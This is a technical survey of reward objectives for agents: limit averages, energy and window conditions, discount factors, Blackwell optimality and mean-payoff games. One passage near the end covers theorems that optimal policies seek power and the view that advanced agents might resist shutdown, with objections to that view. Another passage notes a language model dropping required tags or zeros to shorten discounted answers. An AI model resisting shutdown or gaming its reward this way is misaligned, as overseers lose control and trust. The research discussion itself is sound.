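*Mean-Payoff Automaton Expressions* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2010) uses faster-growing blocks to widen the gap between the two versions. Its example is a word that alternates between blocks of the letters a and b, where the length of each new block is the square of the length of everything before it. One automaton gives weight 1 to each a, and another does the same for each b. Under the inferior version, both averages are 0. Under the superior version, both are 1, although every step contains only one of the letters. An agent rewarded with superior averages could therefore receive the maximum reward for two incompatible goals by switching between them less and less often.

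The limit-inferior version is therefore the cautious choice for a reward and the limit-superior version for a cost, because negating the weights turns a reward into a cost and swaps the two limits.

### Averages and expectations

In a random environment, the designer also has to decide whether to take the average or the expectation first. *Lecture Notes on Partially Known MDPs*, a 2021 text with that title, first takes the lower limit average of each run and then the expectation over runs:

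E [ lim inf (T→∞) (r₁ + … + r_T)/T ]

In contrast, *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs* (2021) uses the convention common in reinforcement learning, which takes expectations first and then averages them over time:

lim (N→∞) (1/N) E [ r₀ + … + r_{N−1} ]

The average of the expectations and the expectation of the averages can differ when the averages of individual runs do not converge. Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin at the start. On heads it follows Hutter's sequence, and on tails it follows the same sequence with 0s and 1s exchanged. The expected weight of every step is 1/2, so the average of the expectations is 1/2. But every run has a lower average of 1/3, so the expectation of the averages is 1/3. In a large fleet of such machines, the mean output across the fleet is about 1/2 at every step, but each machine's own running average keeps returning to about 1/3.

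When weights are bounded, Fatou's lemma implies that the expected lower limit of a run's running averages is at most the lower limit of their expected values. The two are equal under a finite-memory policy in a finite MDP because the averages converge.

Exchanging an expectation with a maximum can change the result. If a run is equally likely to give the rewards 10 then 0, or 0 then 10, the largest expected reward at any step is 5, but the expected peak reward is 10 because every run reaches 10. Tang and colleagues note that an early method for maximising the peak reward made this exchange and so optimised the wrong quantity.

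Even a correctly defined expectation may not match the value of any individual run. *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives* (Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a file server that gives a user 2,000 kB/s with probability 0.2 and 20 kB/s with probability 0.8. The expected rate of 416 kB/s suits the administrator, but no user ever gets it. A user who needs at least 1,500 kB/s cares about the probability of getting that rate, which is 0.2. Brázdil and colleagues call the administrator's goal an expectation objective and the user's a satisfaction objective.

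### Several weights at once

Instead of ranking the components of a weight vector by priority, a designer can take a separate limit average for each and leave the trade-off between the goals open. Usually no single policy is then best for every component, so the result is a Pareto curve, the set of outcomes in which no component can improve without another getting worse.

Brázdil and colleagues show that reaching a point on this curve can require both memory and random choices. Their smallest example can be pictured as a robot that starts at site 1 and can either stay there or move permanently to site 2. It earns weight 1 on the first component for each step at site 1, and on the second for each step at site 2. If the robot tosses a coin once to decide whether to stay forever or move, its expected averages are (0.5, 0.5). A memoryless policy has to toss the coin again at every step. If it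 has any chance of moving at each step, it eventually moves with probability 1 and gets (0, 1), and if it never moves, it gets (1, 0). One bit of memory with random choices is always enough for expected averages.

Every run neglects one site completely, even though the value (0.5, 0.5) looks balanced. If each run has to be balanced, the minimum of the two averages is a better measure, and it is 0 for every run here. Since deterministic limit-average automata are not closed under minimum, Chatterjee and colleagues use mean-payoff automaton expressions, which combine the values of several deterministic automata by maximum, minimum and sum. These expressions are closed under all three operations and under complement, and the standard questions about them remain decidable. However, the operations apply to whole runs, so an expression does not generally give each step a single weight that an agent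 could receive as its reward.

### Energy conditions

An energy condition deals with harm that a limit average would forgive. The agent starts with a credit c₀, and the running total of the weights is added to it. As *Energy Parity Games* (2010) defines the condition, the balance must never fall below zero:

c₀ + v₀ + … + vₙ₋₁ ≥ 0 for every n

If each step of the machine uses 2 units, every weight in the three schedules drops by 2. Quick becomes 4, −1, −1, … and eventually exhausts any finite credit. Steady becomes −2, −2, 1, 1, … and needs a credit of 4 to cover its first two steps. Bursty repeats −2, −2, −2, 6 and needs a credit of 6, because its total falls to −6 before each positive weight.

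With a finite credit, this condition guarantees a limit average of at least 0 and bounds the deficit at every step. The million steps of −1,000 from the earlier example would require a credit of a billion. The condition also rules out harm that continues for ever but becomes rarer. If the weight is −1 at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and 0 otherwise, the limit average is 0 but the running total falls without bound.

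The condition's weakness is that a surplus can offset later harm. After 1,000 steps, Steady with a credit of 4 has a balance of 998, enough for 499 consecutive steps of weight −2. It also gives only a yes or no, so it does not rank the behaviours that satisfy it. Designers can combine it with another objective. *Energy Parity Games* pairs it with omega-regular conditions, so that a server must answer every request without running out of power.

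*Average-energy games (full version)* (2015) studies a finer measure, the long-run average of the running total. For Bursty, the totals after successive steps are −2, −4, −6 and 0, with an average of −3. If the large weight came first in each round, the totals would be 6, 4, 2 and 0, with an average of 3. The limit average of the weights is 0 in both cases.

### Averages over a bounded window

A limit average may also allow ever longer periods of poor service. For example, a run could have 1 step of weight −2 followed by 1 of weight 2, then 2 of each, then 3 of each, and so on. Its limit average is 0, but each bad period is longer than the one before. *Stochastic Window Mean-Payoff Games* (2023) identifies this as a weakness of the ordinary limit-average objective.

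*Looking at Mean-Payoff and Total-Payoff through Windows* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2013) therefore defines objectives that require the average to recover within a limited time. A window opens at each step and closes as soon as the sum of the weights since then is at least 0. In the fixed-window objective, the designer chooses a length ℓ, and from some point on every window must close within ℓ steps. The bounded-window objective requires only that some finite ℓ meet this condition.

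With the charge of 2 per step, Bursty satisfies the fixed-window objective for ℓ = 4 but not for ℓ = 3, because −2, −2, −2, 6 takes four steps to recover. Steady satisfies it for ℓ = 1, since the objective is prefix-independent and its first two steps do not count. *Expected Window Mean-Payoff* (2018) distinguishes these objectives from "direct" versions, in which every window from the first step onwards has to close in time. Under the direct version Steady needs ℓ = 6, because it loses 4 over the first two steps and then takes four steps of weight 1 to recover. Quick fails for every length under both versions.

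Chatterjee and colleagues motivate the window objective with a server that has two types of client. An ordinary limit average lets the server neglect one type for a very long time if it makes up for this later, but a window requires it to restore the balance within a period the designer can choose. In a game with one weight per edge, a player who can force an average strictly above 0 can also satisfy the window objective for some bounded window length. If any window length works, so does (|S| − 1)(|S|·W + 1), where |S| is the number of states and W is the largest absolute weight. With 10 states and weights of at most 8, this length is 729 steps.

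The window makes the specification stricter, so it can reject a behaviour with an excellent long-run average because the behaviour occasionally accepts low rewards for a long stretch to earn more later. The agent may also need memory to track open windows, and the amount can grow with the window length. Like an energy condition, a window objective is either met or not met, so ranking the acceptable behaviours requires another criterion.

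### Nested automata for response times

Average response time is a standard example of a limit average, and Chatterjee and colleagues used it as one in 2010. This is accurate if the values being averaged are the response times, but an automaton that reads requests and grants must first produce those times. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Otop (2015) show in *Nested Weighted Automata* that an ordinary limit-average automaton cannot do so, because its value never exceeds its largest weight, whereas the average response time has no upper limit.

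The server automaton's delay penalty measures the share of steps in which a request is waiting, rather than the average response time. Suppose one server receives a request every 100 steps and makes it wait for 10, while another receives one every 20 steps and makes it wait for 2. Requests are waiting in a tenth of all steps in both cases, but the average response times are 10 and 2. *Bidirectional Nested Weighted Automata* (2017) likewise distinguishes average response time from average workload, the average number of requests pending at a given position.

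A nested weighted automaton uses separate automata for counting and averaging. A master automaton reads the whole word and starts a subordinate automaton at every request. The subordinate adds 1 for each step until the next grant, then returns the total and stops. The master automaton uses each total as the weight of its request and takes the limit average of these weights. Steps without a request produce no weight, so they do not count toward the average. If the waits alternate forever between 3 steps and 1 step, the value is 2.

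The construction needs an unlimited number of counters. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Otop give a word with two kinds of request in which n requests of each kind arrive before any grant, so 2n subordinate automata are running when the first grant comes. The product with a finite MDP can therefore be infinite, and the weight of a request is unknown until its grant. Some questions that are decidable for ordinary weighted automata are undecidable for certain nested ones, though average response time falls within the decidable cases.

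Capping each response time makes a finite machine sufficient again. If every wait above, say, 50 steps counts as 50, an ordinary automaton can guess each request's value when the request arrives and check the guess later. This automaton may be exponentially larger than the nested one, and because it guesses, it doesn't directly provide a reward during training. The cap also removes any reason to prefer a wait of 51 steps to a wait of a million.

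Boker and colleagues point out that without a cap, the value can be infinite even if every request gets a grant. For instance, if successive requests wait 1, 2, 3, … steps, the average over the first n is (n + 1)/2, which grows without bound. This improves on the condition □(r → ◇g), which a server with these growing waits satisfies. But the master automaton still takes a limit average, so any finite number of very long waits don't affect the value if all later requests get a prompt answer.

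## Setting the discount factor

Of the six aggregators above, only the discounted sum has a parameter for the designer to set, the discount factor γ. Changing γ can change the optimal behaviour as much as changing the weights can.

### What γ measures

A run with weight 1 at every step has the discounted sum 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). This sum is called the effective horizon, which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. Steps beyond the horizon still add to the sum. With γ = 0.9, the first 10 steps account for 65% of the total, and it takes 22 steps to reach 90%.

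In Shapley's games, 1 − γ is the chance that play stops after each step. A run then lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average, and the discounted sum equals the expected undiscounted sum of the weights up to the stop. Some real systems do stop this way, and their stopping chance determines γ. For example, if a machine has a 1% chance of breaking down for good after each shift, γ is 0.99.

Often nothing about the application determines the discount factor γ. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, point out that in some applications γ serves only to make an algorithm converge or to reduce the variance of its estimates. A value chosen for that reason still determines which behaviour is optimal.

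The right discount factor also depends on how long a step lasts. With γ = 0.99, a weight loses half its value after about 69 steps, which is over a minute for a robot that acts once a second. If engineers speed the robot up to ten actions a second without changing γ, the same loss takes about 7 seconds. To keep the original trade-off, they need to set γ to the tenth root of 0.99, about 0.999.

### One set of weights, two optimal behaviours

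The Quick schedule gives 6 and then 1 for ever, and Steady gives 0, 0 and then 3 for ever. Their discounted sums are

- Quick: 6 + γ + γ² + … = 6 + γ/(1 − γ)
- Steady: 3γ² + 3γ³ + … = 3γ²/(1 − γ)

Setting the discounted values of Quick and Steady equal and multiplying by 1 − γ gives 3γ² + 5γ − 6 = 0, whose positive solution is about 0.808. At γ = 0.80, Quick has a value of 10 and Steady 9.6. At γ = 0.82, Quick has a value of 10.6 and Steady 11.2, so the optimal behaviour switches from Quick to Steady with the same weights. The effective horizon at the switching point is 5.2 steps, which fits the undiscounted totals, where Steady overtakes Quick at the sixth step. Bursty is never optimal because its value is below Steady's for every γ between 0 and 1.

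In every finite MDP, the range of γ from 0 to 1 likewise splits into finitely many intervals, each with a policy that is optimal throughout, as Pitera and Stettner (2026) recount in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*. For each γ, some memoryless deterministic policy is optimal for the discounted sum, and there are only finitely many such policies. Each policy's values v satisfy v = r + γPv, where r lists its expected weights in each state and P its transition probabilities. Solving this linear system gives each value as a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Two such ratios are either identical or equal at only finitely many points, so the ranking of the policies changes at only finitely many values of γ.

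The same policy can be optimal in several separate intervals. Grand-Clément and Petrik give an example with three actions:

- The first gives 1 at once and nothing afterwards.
- The second gives 0, 6 and −8, which is worth 6γ − 8γ².
- The third gives 0, 8/3 and −16/9, which is worth 8γ/3 − 16γ²/9.

The first action is optimal for γ up to 1/4, the second from 1/4 to 1/2, and the first again above 1/2, though the third ties with it at exactly 3/4. A designer who finds the same optimum at γ = 0.2 and γ = 0.6 therefore cannot assume it also holds at 0.4. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that two policies can alternate as the optimum any even number of times, at any chosen switching points between 0 and 1.

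It is safer to compute the switching points and keep γ well away from them. At γ = 0.81, Steady is barely optimal, and raising Quick's first weight from 6 to 6.1 makes Quick optimal instead. At γ = 0.9, Steady's lead is large enough that an error of that size would not change which is optimal.

### Policies that stay optimal as γ approaches 1

A designer who cares about the long run but has no particular γ in mind can ask for a policy that is optimal for every γ close enough to 1. Such a policy is called Blackwell optimal, after David Blackwell, who proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has one.

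The proof follows from the intervals. For each starting state, each pair of policies has a largest γ below 1 at which their values cross, unless the values are identical or never cross. There are finitely many of these γ, so the largest of them, γ̄, is also below 1. Above γ̄ the order of the policies' values from each starting state doesn't change, so a policy that is optimal at one such γ is optimal at all of them. For the three schedules, Quick crosses Steady at 0.808 and Bursty at 0.876, so γ̄ is 0.876. The optimal schedule doesn't change after 0.808, because Quick and Bursty both have lower values than Steady when they cross at 0.876.

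The argument requires a finite MDP. In an example from Hutter, an agent that acts in cycle k receives a single reward of (k − 1)/k, so waiting increases the reward. The best cycle to act in is the 4th for γ = 0.9 and the 32nd for γ = 0.999. It keeps getting later as γ approaches 1, so no single policy stays optimal.

### From the discounted sum to the limit average

Multiplying a discounted sum by 1 − γ turns it into a weighted average, because the factors (1 − γ)γᵗ add up to 1. As γ approaches 1, the share of the first n steps, 1 − γⁿ, shrinks to zero for any fixed n. The normalised value of each schedule then approaches its limit average:

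| γ | Quick | Steady | Bursty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.00 | 1.92 | 1.39 |
| 0.9 | 1.50 | 2.43 | 1.70 |
| 0.99 | 1.05 | 2.94 | 1.97 |
| 0.999 | 1.005 | 2.994 | 1.997 |
| Limit average | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A series shows what the limit average leaves out. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality*, replace γ with the interest rate ρ = (1 − γ)/γ, which approaches 0 as γ approaches 1. If the first weight is discounted too, the value of a fixed memoryless policy is

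g/ρ + h + (terms that vanish as ρ approaches 0)

Here g is the long-run average and h is the policy's head start, the total amount by which its early weights exceed that average (negative if they fall short). For Quick the series begins 1/ρ + 5, because its first weight is 5 above its average. For Steady it begins 3/ρ − 6, because its first two weights are each 3 below its average.

When ρ is small enough, a difference in g outweighs everything else, so a policy with a lower long-run average than another cannot be Blackwell optimal. Every Blackwell-optimal policy is therefore also optimal for the limit average.

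The converse fails because the limit average compares only g. Starting Steady with two million zeros instead of two leaves g unchanged but lowers h from −6 to −6,000,000, so the delayed version is not Blackwell optimal. Intermediate criteria compare g first, then h, then further coefficients of the series. In an MDP with n states, comparing the first n coefficients is enough to find a Blackwell-optimal policy.

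Blackwell optimality still allows early harm in exchange for a better long-run average. Even after a million steps of weight −1,000, Steady has a higher long-run average than Quick, so it is the Blackwell-optimal choice of the two. Its discounted sum exceeds Quick's only when the effective horizon is longer than about 500 million steps. At an ordinary γ of 0.99, Quick has the higher discounted sum, so a lower discount factor can protect against early harm that an objective with a longer horizon would allow.

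### How close to 1 is close enough

Ordinary algorithms for discounted sums can find a Blackwell-optimal policy if the discount factor γ is large enough. Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the threshold above which every policy that is optimal for γ is also Blackwell optimal. In their three-action example, the threshold is 3/4. The first action is optimal for γ from 1/2 up, but the third is also optimal at exactly 3/4, so an algorithm might return it even though it is not Blackwell optimal.

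The bound on the threshold comes from rewriting the equation "these two policies have equal value" as a polynomial equation in γ. One root is the crossing point, and another is always 1. Distinct roots of a polynomial with integer coefficients cannot be arbitrarily close together, so there is a minimum distance between the crossing point and 1. That distance depends on the number of states, the size of the weights and the common denominator of the transition probabilities.

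Allamigeon and colleagues obtain a much larger distance. They compare only policies that differ in a single state, and they write the polynomials in ρ instead of γ, which roughly halves the degree and keeps the coefficients smaller. For n states, whole-number weights of at most W in absolute value, and probabilities with common denominator M, the threshold ρ* satisfies

1/ρ* ≤ 4·W·Mⁿ⁻¹·C(n + 1, ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋)

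where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The effective horizon is 1 + 1/ρ. With 10 states, weights between −8 and 8, and probabilities in tenths, the results are:

| Result | Effective horizon in steps |
|---|---|
| Enough for Blackwell optimality in any MDP of this size, Grand-Clément and Petrik | about 10⁵⁷⁰ |
| Enough for Blackwell optimality in any MDP of this size, Allamigeon and colleagues | about 15 trillion |
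| Necessary in the hardest example of Allamigeon and colleagues | about 15 billion |
| Enough for the limit average if all transitions are deterministic, Allamigeon and colleagues | 5,281 |

In the hardest example, the agent can stay in the starting state and receive 0, or press a button and receive 15. Each press has a 1 in 10 chance of moving the agent to the first state of a chain. From each state before the last, the agent has a 1 in 10 chance of moving further along, and otherwise it returns to the starting state. The last state gives a reward of −1 per step forever, and each press has a one in a billion chance of leading all the way there.

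An agent that keeps pressing the button ends up in the last state with probability 1, so its long-run average is −1 and refusing to press is optimal. Under a discounted sum, refusing becomes optimal only when the effective horizon exceeds about 15 billion steps, or 475 years at one step per second. Pressing is therefore optimal for any γ that engineers normally use.

These thresholds are worst cases. An MDP for the three schedules needs eight states, for which the deterministic bound gives an effective horizon of 2,689 steps, although 5.2 steps are enough. For a small known MDP, computing the actual switching points is therefore much more informative than using the bound.

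When the agent has to learn from samples, even the moderate thresholds require many of them. Allamigeon and colleagues cite methods in which the number of samples grows roughly with the cube of the effective horizon, so a horizon ten times as long requires about a thousand times as many. If the transition probabilities are unknown, M is unknown too, so no γ is certain to be close enough to 1. This is one reason discounted rewards cannot in general replace a condition such as "eventually reach the goal".

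### Plans that reverse themselves

The factors 1, γ, γ², … are only one way to make later weights count for less. A designer could instead divide each weight by 1 plus its delay, which falls steeply at first and then slowly. Suppose the agent can have a weight of 10 at some step or a weight of 15 three steps later:

| Steps until the 10 | Value of the 10 | Value of the 15 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
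| 10 | 10/11 = 0.91 | 15/14 = 1.07 | The later 15 |
| 5 | 10/6 = 1.67 | 15/9 = 1.67 | Neither |
| 0 | 10/1 = 10 | 15/4 = 3.75 | The 10 now |

Ten steps in advance, the agent plans to wait for the reward of 15. When the reward of 10 becomes available, the agent takes it instead, although it has learned nothing new and the weights have not changed. Economists call such preferences time-inconsistent. An agent with these preferences may give up reward to prepare for a plan that it later abandons.

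Under geometric discounting, the agent prefers the 15 exactly when 15γ³ > 10, or γ is above about 0.874. The distance to the choice doesn't change this threshold, because it scales both discounted rewards by the same power of γ.

Robert Strotz (1955) showed in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* that geometric discounting is the only consistent kind when the discount factor depends only on the delay. Let d(k) be the factor for a delay of k steps. To keep the agent from ever changing its mind about two neighbouring steps, the ratio d(k + 1)/d(k) must be the same for every k. If that ratio is γ, then d(k) = γᵏ·d(0).

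Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, let the discount factors change with the agent's age as well. They show that the agent is consistent exactly when, at every later age, its factors for the remaining steps are proportional to the ones it started with for those steps. Dividing by 1 plus the delay meets this condition if the agent always measures the delay from its first step instead of from the present. The 10 and the 15 in the table then keep the values 0.91 and 1.07, and the agent waits as planned. However, the agent has to count its steps, which no finite automaton can do without limit. They also prove that a rational policy exists for an agent that knows it is inconsistent and treats its own later choices as moves in a game.

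### Risk aversion

Geometric discounting guarantees consistency when the agent maximises an expected sum. A designer who wants the agent to avoid risk may replace the expectation of the discounted sum S with

(1/θ) ln E[e^(θS)]

where a negative θ penalises variation. With θ = −0.5, a coin toss between 0 and 10 is worth only 1.37, not its mean of 5.

Suppose an agent can choose between a certain 4 and this coin toss at every step. Discounting shrinks the possible gain at step t to 10γᵗ, and a small gamble carries little risk, so the agent behaves as if its θ were θγᵗ. With γ = 0.9, the optimal policy takes the certain 4 for the first 18 steps and tosses the coin at every step after that, even though the choice is always the same. If the agent recalculated at step 18 with the original θ, it would abandon this plan and take the certain 4 again.

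Pitera and Stettner explain that optimal policies for discounted, risk-sensitive objectives usually change over time in this way, so the classical proof that a Blackwell-optimal policy exists does not apply. A weaker result holds in finite MDPs where every action can lead to every state. For any step n, there is a γ close enough to 1 that the optimal policy's rule at step n, if followed forever, would be optimal for the risk-sensitive long-run average. In the coin example, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 postpones the first toss from step 18 to step 180. At any fixed step, the agent takes the certain 4 once γ is high enough, which is also the best choice for the long-run average.

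An agent that sees only the states of the environment and the automaton cannot follow a policy that changes with time. The designer has to add a step counter to the agent's input or accept a suboptimal policy.

### Discounting to shorten a language model's reasoning

Language models that write out their reasoning before answering often write more than they need to. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) uses γ to shorten the reasoning. A program checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct. The method multiplies this reward by γᴷ, where K is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the reasoning.

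For γ close to 1, the expected reward of a policy that succeeds with probability p, after L steps on average when it succeeds, is approximately

p·(1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1))

Ayoub and colleagues prove that Blackwell-optimal policies have the highest success rate and, among policies with that rate, the shortest successful runs. If γ is too low, a faster but less reliable policy can be optimal. In their example, one policy always succeeds after three or four steps, and another succeeds after two steps with probability p. If three and four steps are equally likely and p is 0.8, the second policy is optimal for every positive γ below about 0.86.

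The experiments compared training with and without discounting on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Some of the results are:

| Model | Mathematics test | Accuracy without discounting | Accuracy with discounting | Mean tokens without | Mean tokens with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.06% | 91.07% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.87% | 81.07% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.80% | 64.55% | 491 | 385 |
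| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.00% | 19.33% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4 | OLYMPIAD | 36.91% | 35.67% | 1,060 | 708 |

Across all twelve combinations of model and test, responses became 13 to 43% shorter. Accuracy fell in three of them, by at most 1.2 percentage points. Accuracy stayed this close partly because Ayoub and colleagues considered only values of γ that did not lower accuracy in training, and reported the one with the shortest responses. Where needed, they also let the discounted models generate more answers per problem, so that both versions had a similar amount of training text. The results therefore show that a suitable γ exists for these tasks, but not that a designer can pick one in advance. In a separate test on a smaller model, lower values of γ kept shortening the responses but could also reduce accuracy.

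Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point when Ayoub and colleagues discounted the whole response instead of only the reasoning. The model sometimes left out formatting tags that the checking program required, or shortened the answer by dropping zeros from long numbers.

### Far-sighted agents and open options

A higher γ also tends to favour actions that keep options open. Suppose one action leads to a final state x, where the agent stays for ever, and another leads to a junction where it can choose among three other final states. Each state has its own weight, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The normalised value of the first action is the weight of x. The value of the second is (1 − γ) times the weight of the junction plus γ times the largest of the three final weights, which is 3/4 on average. The probability that the junction is the better choice is therefore 1/2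 + γ/4. It rises from 1/2 when γ is 0 and the agent looks only one step ahead to nearly 3/4 when γ is close to 1.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) prove general theorems of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, without needing uniform random weights. They take any reward function, swap rewards between states, and count how many of the resulting versions make a given action optimal. In the limit as γ approaches 1, one action is optimal for most versions if it leads to more of the possible long-run outcomes than the other. At a lower γ, timing matters too, and their theorem requires the options after one action to include a copy of everything the agent could do after the other. Since being switched off usually leaves an agent with a single outcome, some researchers take the theorems as a reason to expect advanced agents to resist shutdown.

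Two objections apply to reading the theorems as predictions. First, designers do not draw rewards at random, and an automaton that gives weight 1 in state x and 0 everywhere else makes going to x optimal for every γ. Second, the theorems describe optimal policies, which training may not produce. Turner himself argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that reward shapes what an agent learns without necessarily becoming its goal.

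The first objection is weaker when the designer has specified the wrong reward, because that reward may favour keeping options open even if the intended one does not. But a designer who knows the MDP and has written down the automaton does not need to rely on what most rewards favour, since an algorithm can compute which policies are optimal for the specified reward.

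## Computing the behaviour an objective makes optimal

When the designer combines the environment with the automaton, the product is a graph with a weight on every move. How hard it is to find the best behaviour in that graph depends on who makes the moves that the agent doesn't choose. A small machine with the states *slow*, *fast* and *hot* is enough to compare the cases:

| From | To | Weight | What happens |
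|---|---|---|---|
| slow | slow | 2 | A normal step of production |
| slow | fast | 0 | The machine changes gear |
| fast | hot | 6 | A fast step of production |
| hot | fast | 1 | The machine cools down by itself |
| hot | slow | −3 | The machine needs a repair |

The agent chooses the move from *slow*, and *fast* allows only one move. The move from *hot* could be up to the agent, an opponent or chance.

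### The best loop

Suppose the agent chooses every move and the aggregator is the limit average. Any long walk through a graph with n states consists of loops plus at most n − 1 leftover moves, whose share shrinks to zero as the walk gets longer. No walk can therefore have a higher limit average than the best loop, so the agent does best by going to the loop with the highest mean weight and repeating it for ever. In the machine, the best loop is the one between *fast* and *hot*, with a mean of 3.5. Staying in *slow* has a mean of 2, and the loop through all three states has a mean of 1.

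Listing every loop is impractical in a larger graph, because the number of loops can grow exponentially with the number of states. Richard Karp published an algorithm in 1978 that avoids the list. Let Dₖ(v) be the largest total weight of any walk of exactly k moves from the starting state to v, or −∞ if there is no such walk. Each row of these numbers follows from the one before:

Dₖ(v) = max { Dₖ₋₁(u) + w(u, v) : there is a move from u to v }

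The highest mean of any loop within reach is then

max over v of min over k < n of (Dₙ(v) − Dₖ(v)) / (n − k)

where the calculation skips every entry that is −∞. For the machine, starting in *slow*, the rows are:

| k | slow | fast | hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | −∞ |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

For *fast*, the ratios are (7 − 0)/2 = 3.5 and (7 − 2)/1 = 5, so the minimum is 3.5. The minimum is 2 for both *slow* and *hot*. The largest of the three minima is 3.5, as expected. The walk that gives the entry 7 goes from *slow* to *fast* to *hot* and back to *fast*, so it contains the best loop.

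To see why the formula works, subtract the best mean from every weight. This lowers every ratio by that mean, so the formula should now give 0. The best loop now has a total of 0 and no loop has a positive total, so a heaviest walk to a state never needs a loop and can have fewer than n moves. Dₙ(v) therefore never exceeds the largest of the earlier Dₖ(v), and the minimum for v is never positive. For some state on the best loop, the minimum is exactly 0. To find such a state, take a heaviest walk to a state on the loop and continue round the loop until the walk has n moves. A full trip round the loop adds 0 to the total, so the extended walk is still a heaviest walk to the state where it ends.

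The algorithm looks at each move once per row, so a graph with 1,000 states and 10,000 moves takes about 10 million steps.

### An opponent who makes some of the moves

Now suppose an opponent decides what happens in *hot*. This makes the problem a mean-payoff game, the kind Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski studied. The agent, Max, wants a high limit average, and the opponent, Min, wants a low one.

Each starting state of a mean-payoff game has a value, and each player has a single memoryless strategy that secures that value from every starting state, even against an opponent with unlimited memory. Dorfman and Zwick (2026), in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*, add that neither player gains by randomising, and that the choice between limit inferior and limit superior in defining the payoff makes essentially no difference.

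Their proof starts from a finite game that ends when the first loop is completed, with the mean of that loop as the payoff. This game has a value ν, which can be found by working backwards from the possible endings. Max can use an optimal strategy for this game in the endless game by deleting each completed loop from the history before choosing the next move. At any point, the play so far consists of loops that each average at least ν, plus at most n − 1 leftover moves, so the limit average is at least ν. By the same argument, Min can keep the limit average from exceeding ν, so both games have the same value.

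This strategy still has to remember the path since the last deletion. To show that Max needs no memory, suppose play starts in a state where Max has two possible moves. Min can prepare one strategy in case Max always makes the first move there, and another in case Max always makes the second. Each time Max makes one of the moves, Min resumes the matching strategy. The resulting play interleaves two separate plays, and its average can't be higher than the better of their averages. Max therefore gains nothing by alternating and can always make the better move. Repeating the argument for Max's other states fixes a single move in each.

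In the machine, Max can get an average of 2 by staying in *slow*. If Max changes gear instead, Min always chooses the repair, which holds the average to 1. The value is therefore 2, although an agent that controlled every move could get 3.5.

#### Value iteration

Larger games need an algorithm. The one that Uri Zwick and Michael Paterson analysed in *The Complexity of Mean Payoff Games on Graphs* (1996) solves the game for 1 step, then 2 steps, and so on. Let vₖ(u) be the total weight that Max can secure in k steps from u, with v₀(u) = 0. At a state of Max,

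vₖ(u) = max { w(u, u′) + vₖ₋₁(u′) : there is a move from u to u′ }

and at a state of Min the maximum becomes a minimum. For the machine this gives:

| k | slow | fast | hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | −3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | −1 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 | 12 | 11 | 7 |
| 6 | 14 | 13 | 9 |

From the fourth row on, every entry grows by 2 per step, and 2 is the value of the game. In the second row, with two steps left, the best move from *slow* is to change gear, because the agent collects the 6 and the game ends before the repair, but with more steps left it is better to stay in *slow*.

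Zwick and Paterson proved that vₖ(u)/k differs from the true value by at most 2nW/k, where W is the largest absolute weight. The true value is the mean of a loop with at most n moves, and two different means of this kind are at least 1/(n(n − 1)) apart, so 4n³W rounds are enough to identify it exactly. For the machine, this bound is 648 rounds, far more than necessary. The running time is pseudopolynomial, meaning that it grows with W rather than with the number of digits in W, so a game with weights in the millions may take millions of rounds.

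#### Checking a solution

A designer doesn't have to trust the program that solved the game. Dorfman and Zwick describe a certificate that gives each state a gain g, which is its value, and a bias b, which measures its advantage as a starting point. When all states have the same gain, the biases must satisfy

b(u) = max { w(u, u′) − g + b(u′) }

at every state of Max, with a minimum at every state of Min. In the machine, g = 2 and the biases are 0 for *slow*, −1 for *fast* and −5 for *hot*. At *slow*, for example, staying gives 2 − 2 + 0 = 0 and changing gear gives 0 − 2 − 1 = −3, so the maximum is 0. Any move that attains the maximum or minimum is optimal.

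The gains alone are much less useful. Dorfman and Zwick prove that finding optimal strategies from the values of all states is as hard as solving the game from scratch, up to polynomial factors. Even an optimal strategy for one player doesn't make it easy to find one for the other. A best reply to the known strategy is quick to compute because only one player still has choices, but it need not be optimal, so a controller that uses it can do worse than it should against a different optimal opponent. Suppose Min owns state a and Max owns state b, staying in either state has weight 0, and moving between them has weight −1. If Min always stays in a, moving from b to a is a best reply for Max, because a single −1 doesn't lower the limit average. But if Min always returns to b, which is also optimal for Min, the same strategy gives Max an average of −1, when staying in b would have given 0.

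#### Discounted games

Discounted games also have memoryless optimal strategies for both players. The values of the states are the unique solution of v(u) = max { w(u, u′) + γv(u′) }, again with a minimum in place of the maximum at Min's states. Each round of value iteration multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Dorfman and Zwick note that the optimal strategies can be computed from the values in linear time.

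Policy iteration, the other standard method, repeatedly fixes one player's strategy, computes the other player's best reply, and changes the first player's move wherever another move would be better given the resulting values. In the machine example with γ = 0.9, if Max starts with the strategy of changing gear, Min chooses the repair, and *slow* has a value of 10.96. Staying for one step and then continuing as before would give 2 + 0.9 × 10.96 = 11.86, so Max switches to staying. The value of *slow* rises to 20. Changing gear would now give only 17.55, so the algorithm stops.

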